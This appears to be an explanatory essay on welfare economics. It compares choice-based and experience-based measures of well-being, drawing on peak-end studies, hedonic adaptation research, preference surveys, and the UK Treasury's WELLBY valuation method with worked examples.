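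The researchers concluded that the students simply picked the trial they disliked less in retrospect, rather than deliberately trading half a minute of comfort for a better memory. That trade might have been wise if they had wanted the memory. When people see descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side, they almost always choose the short one, which is good evidence that they care about duration but forget to consider it when they compare memories.

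In a similar experiment with noise, people heard ten seconds of an unpleasant sound at 78 decibels, and then the same sound followed by four more seconds at 66 decibels. They tended to prefer hearing the longer one again, and making the decision ten times did not correct this error.

All these episodes were short, the people in them only endured or watched, and none mixed pleasure with pain. Kahneman and colleagues warn that the exact results may be specific to such situations. A job or a holiday differs in all three respects.

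### Adding a milder ending to a colonoscopy

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the idea in a trial with 682 patients, randomly assigning half of them to a longer procedure. For these patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end of the examination. This was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients less painful than what had come just before. Nobody told the patients which group they were in.

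| | Ordinary procedure | Longer procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 26.8 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it worst in a list of unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The patients who had the longer procedure remembered it as about 10% less unpleasant, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. As evidence that people prefer more pain to less, though, the trial is weaker than the cold-water experiment, because the longer procedure did not measurably increase total pain. Average pain was 3.7 in the ordinary group and 3.5 in the longer-procedure group. Multiplying by the average length of the procedure in each group gives totals of about 99 and 97.

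The researchers also followed the patients for about five years to see whether a better memory of the colonoscopy would make them more likely to return for another, since the procedure can save lives only if patients are willing to have it. The difference in return rates, 48% versus 53%, could easily be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and what the doctor found, the odds of returning were 41% higher in the longer group, but the plausible range was 2% to 96%.

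Patients' memories were somewhat related to whether they returned. Of those who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst experience on the list, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. If a milder ending does bring more people back, even a planner who cares only about total utility might use the flaw in people's memories for their benefit and recommend such an ending, because catching a cancer early is worth a minute of discomfort.

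### When remembering the average is enough

The peak-end rule has held up in part. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak and end of an experience and people's later evaluations of it. Duration had essentially no effect, but the average of the whole experience predicted the evaluations about as well as the peak and end did.

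The peak-end rule is hard to interpret because an examination with a very painful peak usually has a high average too. A researcher who looks only at peaks and ends may therefore be picking up the effect of the average. In the trial with 682 patients, remembered discomfort correlated 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with the worst pain and 0.33 with the pain at the end, so patients seem to have remembered more than the worst and final moments of their examination.

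The difference between an average and a total matters more here than the difference between an average and a peak. Total utility is average feeling multiplied by time, so a person who remembers only the averages will rank two episodes correctly if they last equally long, but may rank them wrongly if they don't. The two dental treatments have averages of 8 and 6.7, so a patient who compared averages would also choose the longer one. A second week of holiday that is as enjoyable as the first doubles the total but leaves the average unchanged.

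Which lunch Joe prefers can depend on the rule by which he remembers them. Each lunch and the afternoon that follows last two and a quarter hours. Cake has a peak of +6 and an end of +1, while fruit has a peak of +4 and an end of +2. If Joe remembers by the peak-end rule, which averages those two numbers, he gets 3.5 for cake and 3 for fruit, and prefers cake. If he remembers the average over the whole period, he gets about 1.6 for cake and 2.2 for fruit, and prefers fruit, provided he notices that the cake is what makes him sluggish.

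Evidence from ordinary life mostly favours the average. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) studied 1,889 people in four German and Polish samples. Four or five times a day for four weeks, the researchers asked participants how happy they felt. At the end they asked for an overall judgement, worded in three ways. The table shows how strongly each part of the record predicted that judgement when the other two parts stayed the same, with 0 meaning no connection.

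| Question | Average of the four weeks | Best moment | Last moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How happy are you in general? | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| How happy were you over the past four weeks? | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| What was your average response? | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The average matters most in every row. The first question is the only one on which the best and last moments both have a clear influence, and it also covers the rest of a person's life, so it is not a pure test of how well people remember the month. Even for that question, the average and the two moments together explained 48% of the differences between people, compared with 46% for the average alone. Peaks and ends mattered somewhat more when Scharbert and colleagues used the best and last weeks instead of single moments.

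They also found an error that may matter more. People remembered being slightly happier during the four weeks than they had reported at the time, and much more anxious, with standardised differences of 0.33 for happiness and 1.20 for anxiety. Someone deciding whether to repeat a demanding month at work may therefore remember being more anxious than they were, even if they give no special weight to the worst day.

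*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) describes research in which people's feelings at the peak and end of an event predicted their evaluations soon afterwards, but less well as the weeks passed. At some point between three and seven weeks after the event, people began to rely more on their general knowledge of such events. The same article cites a study in three countries in which people reconstructed their days. Their average feeling, weighted by how long each episode lasted, best predicted how they judged the day, and they largely ignored how it ended.

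These results are reassuring about choices between ways of spending a day, since every day has the same number of hours, but much less so about choices between a long treatment and a short one.

### Predicting a feeling

People who have never lived beside a runway or lost the use of their legs have little relevant memory to draw on, so they have to predict how it would feel. Even with familiar things, people predict changes in their tastes badly, as Kahneman and Snell found when they asked people to forecast how much they would like ice cream, low-fat yoghurt or a piece of music over a week of having it repeatedly. Most people don't know, for instance, that familiarity alone can make them like something more. People make the same kind of forecast when they decide where to live and which medical treatments to accept, and mistakes there matter much more than mistakes about yoghurt.

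The best-known evidence comes from serious illness. In *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) review studies of people with conditions as severe as paraplegia and kidney failure. These people report moods fairly close to those of healthy people, and much better than healthy people expect their own moods would be in the same situation. *Hedonic adaptation* is the process by which feelings move back towards their earlier level. It also happens after good fortune, and people are surprised to learn that lottery winners are not especially happy.

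Kahneman and Sugden explain mistaken forecasts in two ways. They say that people underestimate how much they will adapt, and that people exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. The second error, known as the *focusing illusion*, fits the weak link between income and daily feeling among the Texas women.

An invented example shows how the two errors combine. Suppose a new runway would lower a resident's mood by 2 points whenever they noticed the aircraft. When surveyed about the noise, the resident thinks of nothing else and imagines feeling this way for all 16 waking hours, a loss of 32 point-hours a day. They would actually notice the aircraft for only four hours, so the loss would be 8. If they also got used to the noise, so that noticing it lowered their mood by 1 point instead of 2, the loss would fall to 4. The forecast would then be eight times too high, by a factor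 of four from focusing and a factor of two from adaptation. The forecast could also be too low if the noise spoiled the resident's sleep and left them irritable without their knowing why.

A third explanation, from Kahneman and colleagues, is that people judge a lasting state by imagining the moment it begins. They estimate what being paraplegic is like after ten years by picturing the catastrophe of becoming paraplegic. The same habit could explain the gap between buying and selling prices. A woman who asks £10 for something she would buy for £5 may be thinking about the moment she gives it up, when what matters for her experience is the weeks without it.

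People adapt to some circumstances more than others. Loewenstein and Ubel say that adaptation is neither universal nor complete, so an official can't assume that residents will get used to aircraft because many patients get used to dialysis. If people living beside a runway never adapt, they are right to predict that their annoyance will last, and an official who discounts that prediction will undercompensate them. The official has to find out how people feel after several years beside a runway.

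Adaptation may also be weaker than it looks. Loewenstein and Ubel acknowledge serious problems with existing measures of happiness. A person in a wheelchair who rates their mood at 7 out of 10 may be comparing it with a hard year in hospital, while a healthy person who gives the same rating has a different comparison in mind. To the extent that this happens, healthy people's gloomy forecasts are less mistaken than they seem.

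Patients themselves would often make large sacrifices to recover what they have lost, and they know what the condition is like. Some may overestimate how much better they would feel after a cure, but they may also care about walking or having working kidneys for reasons other than mood. So the difference between what people would give up to avoid an illness and how they feel when they have it doesn't measure their forecasting error.

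### How often choice and experience part

Mitrouchev thinks that the gap between decision utility and experienced utility is still more of a theoretical assumption than an established fact. Kahneman and his co-authors attributed surprising choices to bad memory or bad prediction. Mitrouchev argues that we can't be sure of that without knowing what people would have chosen if they had been able to maximise their experienced utility, which nobody knows in many situations.

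We have a fairly good idea of what people would choose in the cold-water case, because those who see the two trials described side by side choose less pain. Those choices are hypothetical, but it is hard to believe that real water would reverse them. Mitrouchev's objection is stronger for the decisions that governments care about, because nobody can show a person two complete futures, one with the runway and one without, and record which they pick.

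Mitrouchev also cites two studies that found choice and experience to be closely related. In the first, Carter and McBride tested whether feelings follow the curve that prospect theory uses to describe choices, which is steep near the reference point and flatter for large gains and losses. Feelings did follow it when outcomes were measured against people's expectations or what others had received, but not always when they were measured against past outcomes. The two curves could have the same shape even if people made large mistakes, such as expecting twice as much pleasure as they get from everything they buy. The study found only mixed evidence that losses weigh more heavily than gains in experience as well as in choices, which leaves open Kahneman's suggestion that people who demand a high price to part with something may not miss it very much.

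The second study is a more direct challenge. Akay and colleagues compared the preferences British households revealed through their behaviour with the well-being they reported. The two were very similar on average, and most people's decisions were consistent with maximising their reported well-being. If people regularly misjudged what would make them feel better, we would expect a worse match.

However, an average can conceal errors that cancel out, and a large minority may choose badly even when the majority choose well. Reported well-being may also be a summary judgement rather than a record of moments. A person whose memory leaves out duration could rely on that memory both to make decisions and to answer the survey, and so appear perfectly consistent. To find such an error, researchers would have to compare people's decisions with ratings they made during the experience, as the experimenters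 did with cold water.

Mitrouchev's doubts are therefore justified as a warning against assuming that people usually choose badly. Kahneman and colleagues themselves made the more modest prediction that people would come close to maximising their experienced utility in many situations and fall far short in others.

The evidence suggests that someone who buys the same lunch every week, and feels the effects within hours, has a reasonable chance of learning whether it suits them. People are more likely to misjudge what will feel best when they compare unpleasant episodes of different lengths from memory, as a patient might when choosing between a long treatment and a shorter one, or when they have to imagine a lasting change that they have never experienced and can't easily reverse.

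An official can often correct the first kind of error without choosing for anybody. A hospital could give patients a page comparing how long each treatment lasts and how painful it usually is from minute to minute. Sugden would have no reason to object, because the patients keep all their options. Correcting a forecast is harder. The hospital can report that most people with a given disability feel better than outsiders expect, but a patient still has to decide whether they would be like most people, and whether mood is what they care about.

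## When people knowingly want something other than feeling good

A patient who learns that people with a disability are usually in a good mood may still give up a great deal to avoid the disability. Such a patient expects to feel about as good with it as without it, or better, but still prefers to be without it, so there is no forecasting error for an official to correct.

To find out how often people knowingly want something other than feeling good, researchers have to ask them both what they would choose and what they expect to feel. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked such questions of 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a national telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University.

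### More sleep or more money

One question described two jobs. The first paid $80,000 a year and left time for 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the second paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only about 6. Respondents said which job would give them a happier life and which they would choose. Across all the scenarios, the two answers matched 83% of the time.

The table gives the students' answers to six of their ten choices, in percentages. It leaves out students who expected to be equally happy either way.

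| First option or second option | Same option for both questions | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| Fly home for Thanksgiving or save the fare | 83 | 12 | 5 |
| Concert or birthday | 78 | 15 | 7 |
| More sleep or more income | 75 | 23 | 1 |
| Sociable college or selective college | 75 | 22 | 3 |
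| Follow a passion or a practical career | 62 | 35 | 3 |

The researchers included the fruit scenario as a check, because the choice of fruit affects little except pleasure. Mismatches between happiness and choice were rare there and went in both directions, as they would if people had answered carelessly. With careers, almost all the mismatches went in one direction. Happiness and choice matched least often in the scenarios based on decisions that other students had listed as the most important they had made, including those about college and careers.

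Bad forecasts can't explain the mismatches, because each person answered both questions with the same beliefs. A student who chooses the practical career while believing it would make them less happy is not trying to be as happy as possible, even if that belief is wrong.

People might also give different answers just because they hear two questions and assume the researcher wants a contrast. When Benjamin and colleagues asked each person only one of the questions, the average gap between the share who chose an option and the share who expected to be happier with it fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. So asking both questions may account for about a third of the gap.

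The students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life. Their own happiness accounted for 38% of the variation in their choices, the other 11 aspects together for 21%, and all 12 for 41%. When the researchers considered all 12 at once, a one-point rise in expected happiness went with a rise of 0.46 points on the six-point choice scale. The next largest rises were 0.12 for a sense of purpose and 0.08 each for control over one's life and the happiness of one's family.

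A *hedonist*, someone who thinks that a person's well-being consists only in how their life feels, could cite these numbers, since nothing else predicted choice nearly as well as happiness. But Benjamin and colleagues suspect that the 0.46 is too high. If people value something the survey didn't ask about, and it also makes them happy, the figure for happiness includes the effect of both. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) later found, in *What Do People Want?*, that people gave the most weight to concrete things such as their family's well-being, financial security and health. The weights differed substantially between people in the same demographic group, so an official could not safely apply one set to everybody.

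It is harder to say whether people have good reasons for these choices. In all seven scenarios that offered more money, respondents favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. A theory from the psychologist Christopher Hsee and others would explain this as a mistake, because it holds that people deciding between options give too much weight to things they can count and too little to how they will feel. But people can also want money for their family's sake or for the control it gives them. People also don't always pass up happiness for something nobler. In the Denver waiting room, 12% of respondents expected to be happier doing their duty but would have gone to a concert instead, compared with 7% who expected to be happier at the concert but would have done their duty.

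All these choices were hypothetical, and the happiness questions were about life as a whole or a typical week, not the hour-by-hour total Kahneman proposed. The share of answers that conflicted with choices also depended on the wording. In Denver, it was 17% when the question was about happiness and 11% when it was about satisfaction with life.

### A machine that guarantees happiness

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Anyone who cared only about how their life felt would have every reason to plug in. Someone who refuses presumably wants something else too, such as real friends and not just the experience of having them.

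Refusing to plug in is weaker evidence of a desire for reality than it seems, because plugging in also means leaving the life one has. Suppose someone learns that they have been on the machine since birth and could leave it for a less pleasant real life. If they would stay, but would also have refused to plug in had they started outside, they may be attached to whatever life they already have, as the students were to their coffee mugs. To separate this attachment from a desire for reality, a researcher would have to vary which life people start with.

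Even so, attachment doesn't help the hedonist, since a person who keeps a less pleasant life because it is their own wants something other than pleasure. The hedonist has a better answer if people refuse because they doubt the machine would work, since they are then worried about how they would feel.

Benjamin and colleagues note that such thought experiments focus on extreme situations. Their own respondents passed up happiness in ordinary choices, for a higher salary or a plane fare. Loewenstein and Ubel cite Sigmund Freud, who was in great pain from illness but refused anything stronger than aspirin. "I prefer to think in torment than not to be able to think clearly," he said. The word "torment" suggests that the pleasure of thinking did not outweigh his pain, although a hedonist could argue that it did.

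### Eighteen months for a working bowel

Loewenstein and Ubel's main evidence comes from patients who have adapted well and still want their health back. Patients with colostomies, whose waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen, reported moods similar to other people's. Researchers asked them to imagine they had ten years to live and to say how much of that time they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowels. The median answer was 18 months. Many dialysis patients would give up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys.

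Judged by total utility, the colostomy patients' trade makes sense only if they expect to feel much better afterwards. They would exchange 120 months of life for 102, so each remaining month would have to feel about 18% better to make up the loss. If their mood hardly changed, they would lose almost 15% of their total utility.

Perhaps they wrongly expect a large improvement. In an experiment that Loewenstein and Ubel describe, people thought about good and bad events in their past and how their feelings about them had changed with time. This exercise improved their forecasts, raising their ratings of the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. But in a further study, the exercise had no significant effect on how many years of life people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability.

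There is fairly good evidence that the patients really had adapted, though a defender of experienced utility might say they are more miserable than they report. To test whether patients use the rating scale differently, researchers asked people with diabetes or emphysema, and people with neither, to rate 26 other circumstances, including dandruff and an unpleasant boss. The patients rated these much as everyone else did, but rated their own illness as less bad.

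People also care about how a life ends. Loewenstein and other researchers asked respondents to compare two patients who die after 30 days in intensive care, one of whom has less pain, more control over their surroundings, more say in their treatment or better support for their family. Respondents shortened that patient's life until the two lives seemed equally good. The median respondent would give up 8.3 months for all four improvements. Total utility would justify that choice only if the improvements added as much good feeling to one month as eight months of healthy life would provide.

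That figure may be inflated, because people asked about dying are likely to exaggerate its importance. Support for the family is also partly a benefit to other people. But Loewenstein and Ubel think the answers fit a wider pattern, in which people want their lives to make a good story. Such a story usually has setbacks that the person overcomes, whereas someone maximising total utility would avoid them if they could.

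Kahneman had acknowledged something similar when he and Sugden compared memory to a photograph album. If people want a good story or a good album more than pleasant hours, adding up how good each hour felt measures the wrong thing. Officials could still judge policies without relying on people's choices by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, which is closer to asking about the story. The differences between people support Sugden's position more strongly, since one person may want an eventful life and another a comfortable one, and both can pursue what they want if they have the options.

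### Informed choices and their limits

Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that neither choice nor experience is an adequate standard alone. Choices reflect people's mistakes, while measures of experience leave out things people have good reason to care about. They want governments to combine the two case by case. A patient choosing a treatment should receive convincing information about how each outcome feels from day to day, and then decide by whatever criteria they like. For public decisions, they suggest giving the same kind of information to a random sample of citizens, who would discuss it at leisure and make proposals.

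Under this arrangement, measured experience informs the decision, but people's preferences determine it. A panel that learned how well colostomy patients adapt could still vote to pay for surgery to reverse colostomies, and on the evidence above it probably would.

The difficulty is that information doesn't always remove mistakes. Loewenstein and Ubel report a hypothetical choice between two operations for colon cancer:

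| Outcome | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|
| Cure without complications | 80% | 80% |
| Cure with one of four complications | 0% | 4% |
| Death | 20% | 16% |

More than 90% of people said they would rather live with any one of the complications than die. For them the second operation is better, because it replaces a 4% chance of death with a 4% chance of something they prefer to death. Most people chose the first operation anyway, and repeated attempts to change their minds mostly failed. They had all the relevant facts, so a government that followed their informed choices would let more of them die to avoid complications they mind less than death.

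Hausman (2010), in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, nevertheless argues that economists should keep using preference satisfaction to measure welfare. He thinks information about happiness may sometimes help, but that "happiness" is too ambiguous, and the objections to equating it with welfare too serious, for it to replace preferences. He also criticises the view, which he associates with Kahneman, that welfare is the sum of momentary pleasures. That view is stronger than the one Kahneman and colleagues took in 1997, when they held that deciding whether experience was the right test in a given case required a separate value judgement.

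Someone can rely on preferences in practice as a measure of welfare without believing that getting what one wants is the same as being better off. A colostomy patient's wish for surgery is evidence that surgery would benefit them, because they know what they care about and what their days are like. The evidence is weaker if they have misunderstood the operation.

In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) argues that regulators should start by respecting people's choices about their own lives, provided that the choices are well informed and sufficiently free from bias. He adds that regulators may have grounds to override even these choices, because the ends people choose might make their lives go less well. A regulator who does this needs some account of a good life that doesn't come from the person's own choices, and it is hard to see why Freud should have accepted such an account.

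### Sacrifices

Hedonists can answer much of this evidence well by pointing out that people may care about things other than their own good. A parent might stay in a loveless marriage for the sake of the children. The parent gets what they want, so by the standard of preference satisfaction they are better off for staying. But most of us would say the parent has made a sacrifice, and it would not be a sacrifice if it left them better off. Hedonists can easily explain this by saying that the parent feels worse but accepts it because the children matter more.

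The same reply applies to the student who chooses a birthday over a concert out of duty, and to anyone who works miserably to benefit later generations. To measure a person's own welfare, an economist would have to separate preferences about that welfare from the person's other preferences. This is difficult when one choice involves both, as when a dying patient wants less pain and more support for their family.

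Another reply is that people who make sacrifices would feel even worse if they didn't. Loewenstein and Ubel are sceptical but know of no evidence against it. They object more strongly to the claim that such people must be maximising their happiness because otherwise they would act differently. This claim makes the hedonist's theory true by definition, so no evidence could count for or against it.

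None of these replies works as well for Freud or the colostomy patients. Freud wanted to think clearly himself, and the patients want their own bodies to work. A hedonist can insist that they are mistaken about what is good for them, but then has to explain why a person's good excludes something the person wants for themselves, understands well and would give up a lot to get.

### Contentment with very little

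Loewenstein and Ubel begin their article with a passage from a Stefan Zweig story. The narrator recalls that he was once not unhappy, because his wishes were almost always satisfied. Only a later experience made him expect more from his emotions. Before that experience, he would have scored well both on how he felt and on whether he got what he wanted.

The narrator lacks nothing that a government could provide, but the same thing can happen to people who are badly deprived. An *adaptive preference* is one a person has formed to fit what they can get. Suppose Amina lives in a country that bars women from paid work. She grew up expecting to stay at home, her days are pleasant enough, and she has no wish for a job. When researchers ask her to reconstruct the previous day, they find little wrong, and when they ask what she would pay for the right to work, she says she would pay nothing. An official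 who relied on either answer would conclude that the ban does her no harm.

Correcting Amina's preferences may not help, because she may understand the law perfectly and make no errors of reasoning. Asking what she would want if she had grown up elsewhere might tell us little about her actual wishes, because her life would have been so different.

The opportunity criterion does better here. The ban prevents an employer and Amina from making a deal they might both want, and Sugden's test doesn't require her to want it now. But suppose the country repeals the ban, and Amina still can't get a job because she never learned to read. She is free to make any trade with what she has, so a competitive market could pass Sugden's test while leaving her with very few options.

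Loewenstein and Ubel discuss a standard that covers this second case. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge how well people are doing by their *capabilities*, the valuable things they are actually able to do and be. By that standard Amina is deprived as long as she cannot read, however content she is. But someone has to decide which capabilities count, which risks imposing on her. The risk is smaller if the government only adds to her options, for example by offering evening classes that she can decline.

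### Norma's dilemma

Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, explain why giving people another option may harm them, and why we cannot learn from their choices whether it does. In an example they take from the economists Koszegi and Rabin, a woman called Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would love to have it all, but she would feel terrible about taking it when she could have shared.

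Suppose she values the whole sum at 10 and half of it at 5, and guilt subtracts 8 if she passes up an equal split.

| Situation | Norma keeps everything | Norma gets half |
|---|---|---|
| Norma decides | 10 − 8 = 2 | 5 |
| Somebody else decides | 10 | 5 |

If a woman has to divide money between herself and someone else, she splits it equally. An official who copied her choice would do the same, although she would be happier if he gave her everything. Asking whether she would like to hand over the decision doesn't reveal this. If she knows that whoever takes over will give her all the money, handing over the decision is a way of taking it, so she feels guilty and refuses.

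Suppose a utility function U(X, x) fits all of a person's choices, where X is the set of options and x is the option they pick. If we add any quantity W(X) that depends only on the set, the new function, U(X, x) + W(X), fits the same choices equally well, because W(X) is the same for every option in the set. But W(X) could be large and positive for one set and large and negative for another, so the choices people make from each set don't show whether they are better off facing one set or the other.

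Bernheim and colleagues describe a worker who gets anxious when planning for retirement and saves a lot to relieve the anxiety. The worker might prefer a modest state pension that lets them ignore the subject, but no carefully considered choice could reveal that preference, because thinking about retirement brings on the anxiety.

One solution is to ask people how they feel, but Bernheim and colleagues object that a single question about happiness leaves the respondent to combine many feelings. Suppose Norman rates his state as 3 for hunger and 6 for fatigue, where higher is better. If he says his happiness is 4, he has given hunger twice the weight of fatigue. If he says his satisfaction is 5, he has given fatigue twice the weight of hunger. The weights depend on how he interprets "happiness" and "satisfaction", not on how much hunger and fatigue matter to him.

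Their solution is to ask about several feelings and weight them using people's choices. In an online experiment, they analysed data from 2,740 people who divided small sums with a partner. In one round, participants could choose $2 each, or $4 for themselves and nothing for the partner. In other rounds a computer imposed the division. Participants rated their guilt, pride, sense of fairness and other reactions to each outcome. Guilt, unfairness and satisfaction with the money all helped to predict choices, even after the researchers controlled for overall happiness and satisfaction.

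Using these weights, the researchers estimated that people were better off when the computer imposed a division without mentioning an alternative than when they chose the same division themselves. The difference was larger for unequal divisions. Some people who chose to share would therefore have done better if the computer had given them more, as Norma would.

That result is awkward for Sugden, whose criterion never counts an extra option as a harm. He could ask whether Norma would agree to an arrangement that left her no choice, but agreeing would also make her feel responsible. Yet when Bernheim and colleagues surveyed people about measures such as larger penalties for withdrawing retirement savings early, people expected to benefit more if taking part was voluntary. A choice can evidently be a burden in one setting and a benefit in another, so officials would need to ask people about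 each setting.

The method also assumes that people ultimately care only about their own states of mind, which many people in this section would reject. Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge that Nozick's machine challenges this assumption. If a colostomy patient wants a working bowel for its own sake, the researchers will mistake that wish for a desire for some feeling that happens to go with it when they calculate their weights.

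## How governments use the two standards

The UK Treasury lets officials use both people's preferences and people's reports about their lives to judge policies. Officials can value some effects of a policy by what people would pay for them, and others by how much they change people's satisfaction with life. Life satisfaction differs from what Kahneman proposed to measure, which was people's experience from moment to moment.

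### Two ways to put a price on quiet

In its current Green Book, HM Treasury tells officials to start with market prices. When something has no reliable price, they can study behaviour, such as how much more people pay for a house near a park. The Treasury thinks people's answers about what they would pay are often biased or inconsistent, so officials should ask for them only if there is no good evidence from behaviour.

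Well-being valuation estimates what a good is worth in money without asking anyone to name a price. Researchers ask a large sample of people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10, and separately record their income, health, exposure to noise and so on. They then estimate how much satisfaction changes with each of these when the others stay the same. Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, gives the formula for converting these estimates into money. If a unit of some good raises life satisfaction by c_G and a pound of income raises it by c_Y, the good is worth c_G ÷ c_Y pounds. For example, if a quieter street adds 0.05 points and an extra £1,000 a year adds 0.02, the quiet is worth £2,500 a year.

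The people in the survey already live on quiet or noisy streets, so they don't have to predict how either would feel. But the value put on quiet depends heavily on the estimated effect of income. If £1,000 added only 0.01 points, the same quiet would be worth £5,000. Officials who used their own estimates would get very different results, and the Treasury has set a standard price instead.

### The price of a WELLBY

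A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000.

The low figure comes from the monetary value of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health. The Treasury valued a QALY at £70,158 in 2019 prices. It assumed that people with no health problems rate their lives at about 8, and that a life rated at 1 is about as bad as being dead. A QALY is therefore worth seven points for a year, and a seventh of £70,158 is £10,023. The rating of 1 is uncertain. In a small British study, people put the point at which life stops being worth living at about 2, which would make a WELLBY worth £11,693.

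The high figure comes from research on income. Life satisfaction rose by 1.96 points each time income was multiplied by about 2.7 (a one-unit rise in its natural logarithm). At average earnings of £30,673, a small gain in satisfaction therefore requires extra income at a rate of £30,673 ÷ 1.96, or £15,649, per point. The Treasury rounded both figures and took the midpoint.

The Treasury describes the result as an average willingness to pay. That description fits the low figure, which goes back to surveys of what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. It fits the high figure less well, because that calculation involves no choices or payments. The price of a WELLBY combines evidence about preferences with evidence about satisfaction, and officials multiply it by a measured change in satisfaction.

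They also have to bring the price up to date:

Price now = £13,000 × (price level now ÷ price level in 2019) × (real GDP per person now ÷ real GDP per person in 2019)^1.3

The last term is included because an extra pound matters less to people as they get richer, so it takes more pounds to match one point of satisfaction. CEP, an economics research centre at the London School of Economics, gives the value as £15,920 in 2024 prices. The underlying guidance has not changed. Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026) records that in June an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update it. She cited the 2021 version and announced no update.

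### When officials may use it

Officials need good evidence that a policy *causes* a change in satisfaction, ideally from a randomised trial or a chance event that affects some people but not others like them. They must also account for how long the change lasts, so a gain of 0.2 points that lasts six months counts as 0.1 WELLBYs, or £1,300. They use the same monetary value per WELLBY for rich and poor people, and for gains and losses.

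Some effects, such as health effects measured in QALYs, already have an established monetary value, so adding a WELLBY value for the same effect would count it twice. The Treasury also warns that life satisfaction surveys are unlikely to detect small or uncertain benefits, such as a slightly safer road, and that they poorly measure the value of things people care about but never use. The surveys would probably miss the value people place on mountain gorillas, which Sugden's market simulation may also leave out.

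The OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* describes a 2022 estimate that raising life satisfaction in the lowest-scoring quarter of places to the UK average would be worth between £57 billion and £92 billion. The higher figure is about 1.6 times the lower one, which matches the ratio between the high and low values of a WELLBY (£16,000 and £10,000), so the £35 billion gap may come entirely from uncertainty about that value.

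HM Treasury allows officials to use any of these totals to compare different ways of meeting the same objective, but not to compare proposals with different objectives. For example, an official can use WELLBYs to choose between two designs for a mental health service, but not to decide whether the country needs the service more than a bypass.

### A new façade or a quieter road

Suppose a council has £1 million to improve life on an estate of 1,000 residents beside a busy road. It could give the buildings a handsome new façade or lay a quieter road surface. The figures below are invented and ignore discounting.

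| | New façade | Quieter road |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £1 million | £1 million |
| Average willingness to pay | £1,500 | £600 |
| Total willingness to pay | £1.5 million | £0.6 million |
| Gain in life satisfaction per resident | 0.05 in year one, 0.01 in year two, then nothing | 0.03 a year for five years |
| Total WELLBYs | 60 | 150 |
| Value at £13,000 each | £0.78 million | £1.95 million |

The façade is worth £500,000 more than it costs when judged by willingness to pay, and the road £400,000 less. Life satisfaction reverses the ranking, with the road worth £950,000 more than it costs and the façade £220,000 less. The price of a WELLBY doesn't change this second ranking, because the road produces 150 WELLBYs and the façade 60. It affects only whether each project is worth doing at all. The façade would break even at £16,667 per WELLBY, just above the Treasury's range.

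The council's choice of ranking should depend on why the residents would pay so much for the façade. They may not have realised how soon they would stop noticing it, or they may know this and still want to live in a building that doesn't look neglected. The council could tell them how quickly people on other estates got used to a new façade, then ask again. If they would still pay £1,500, a forecasting error is a much less convincing explanation.

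The council would also struggle to measure the gains in satisfaction. *The 2026 UK Wellbeing Report* (World Wellbeing Movement, 2026) describes the fall in average UK life satisfaction from 7.71 in 2019 to 7.51 in 2025 as "quite substantial". A gain of 0.03 is less than a sixth of that. If people's answers have a standard deviation of two points, researchers would need about 70,000 people with a quieter road and 70,000 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The estate has 1,000. The council would have to borrow an estimate from larger studies of noise and hope that it applies. A willingness-to-pay survey could easily distinguish £600 from £1,500, although both answers might rest on bad forecasts.

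### Floods and aircraft

Anglian Water, an English water company, commissioned research that allows the two standards to be compared. The researchers matched answers to a national life satisfaction survey with flood records, and compared people who had experienced floods with people who hadn't. HM Treasury lists the resulting values, calculated at £13,000 per WELLBY, alongside values from surveys of what customers would pay to reduce the risk of flooding.

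| Flooding, per property | Value from life satisfaction | Value from stated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Water inside the home | £42,172 | £32,869 |
| Sewage inside the home | £145,220 | £101,500 |
| Sewage outside the home | £16,375 | £7,200 |

Both methods rank the three kinds of flood in the same order, but the life satisfaction values are 28%, 43% and 127% higher. A scheme that cost £35,000 for each home it saved from flooding with water would pass only if judged by the life satisfaction values. The Treasury suggests that the values may differ because the surveys asked customers about a hypothetical risk, whereas the life satisfaction data came from people who had been flooded.

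But the life satisfaction values measure the harm of a flood only indirectly. The estimated effect of water inside the home was 0.273 points, which would be worth only £3,549 for one person for a whole year. Most of the £42,172 depends on the further steps the researchers used to reach a value for each property. They also acknowledge that factors missing from their data may explain part of the effect.

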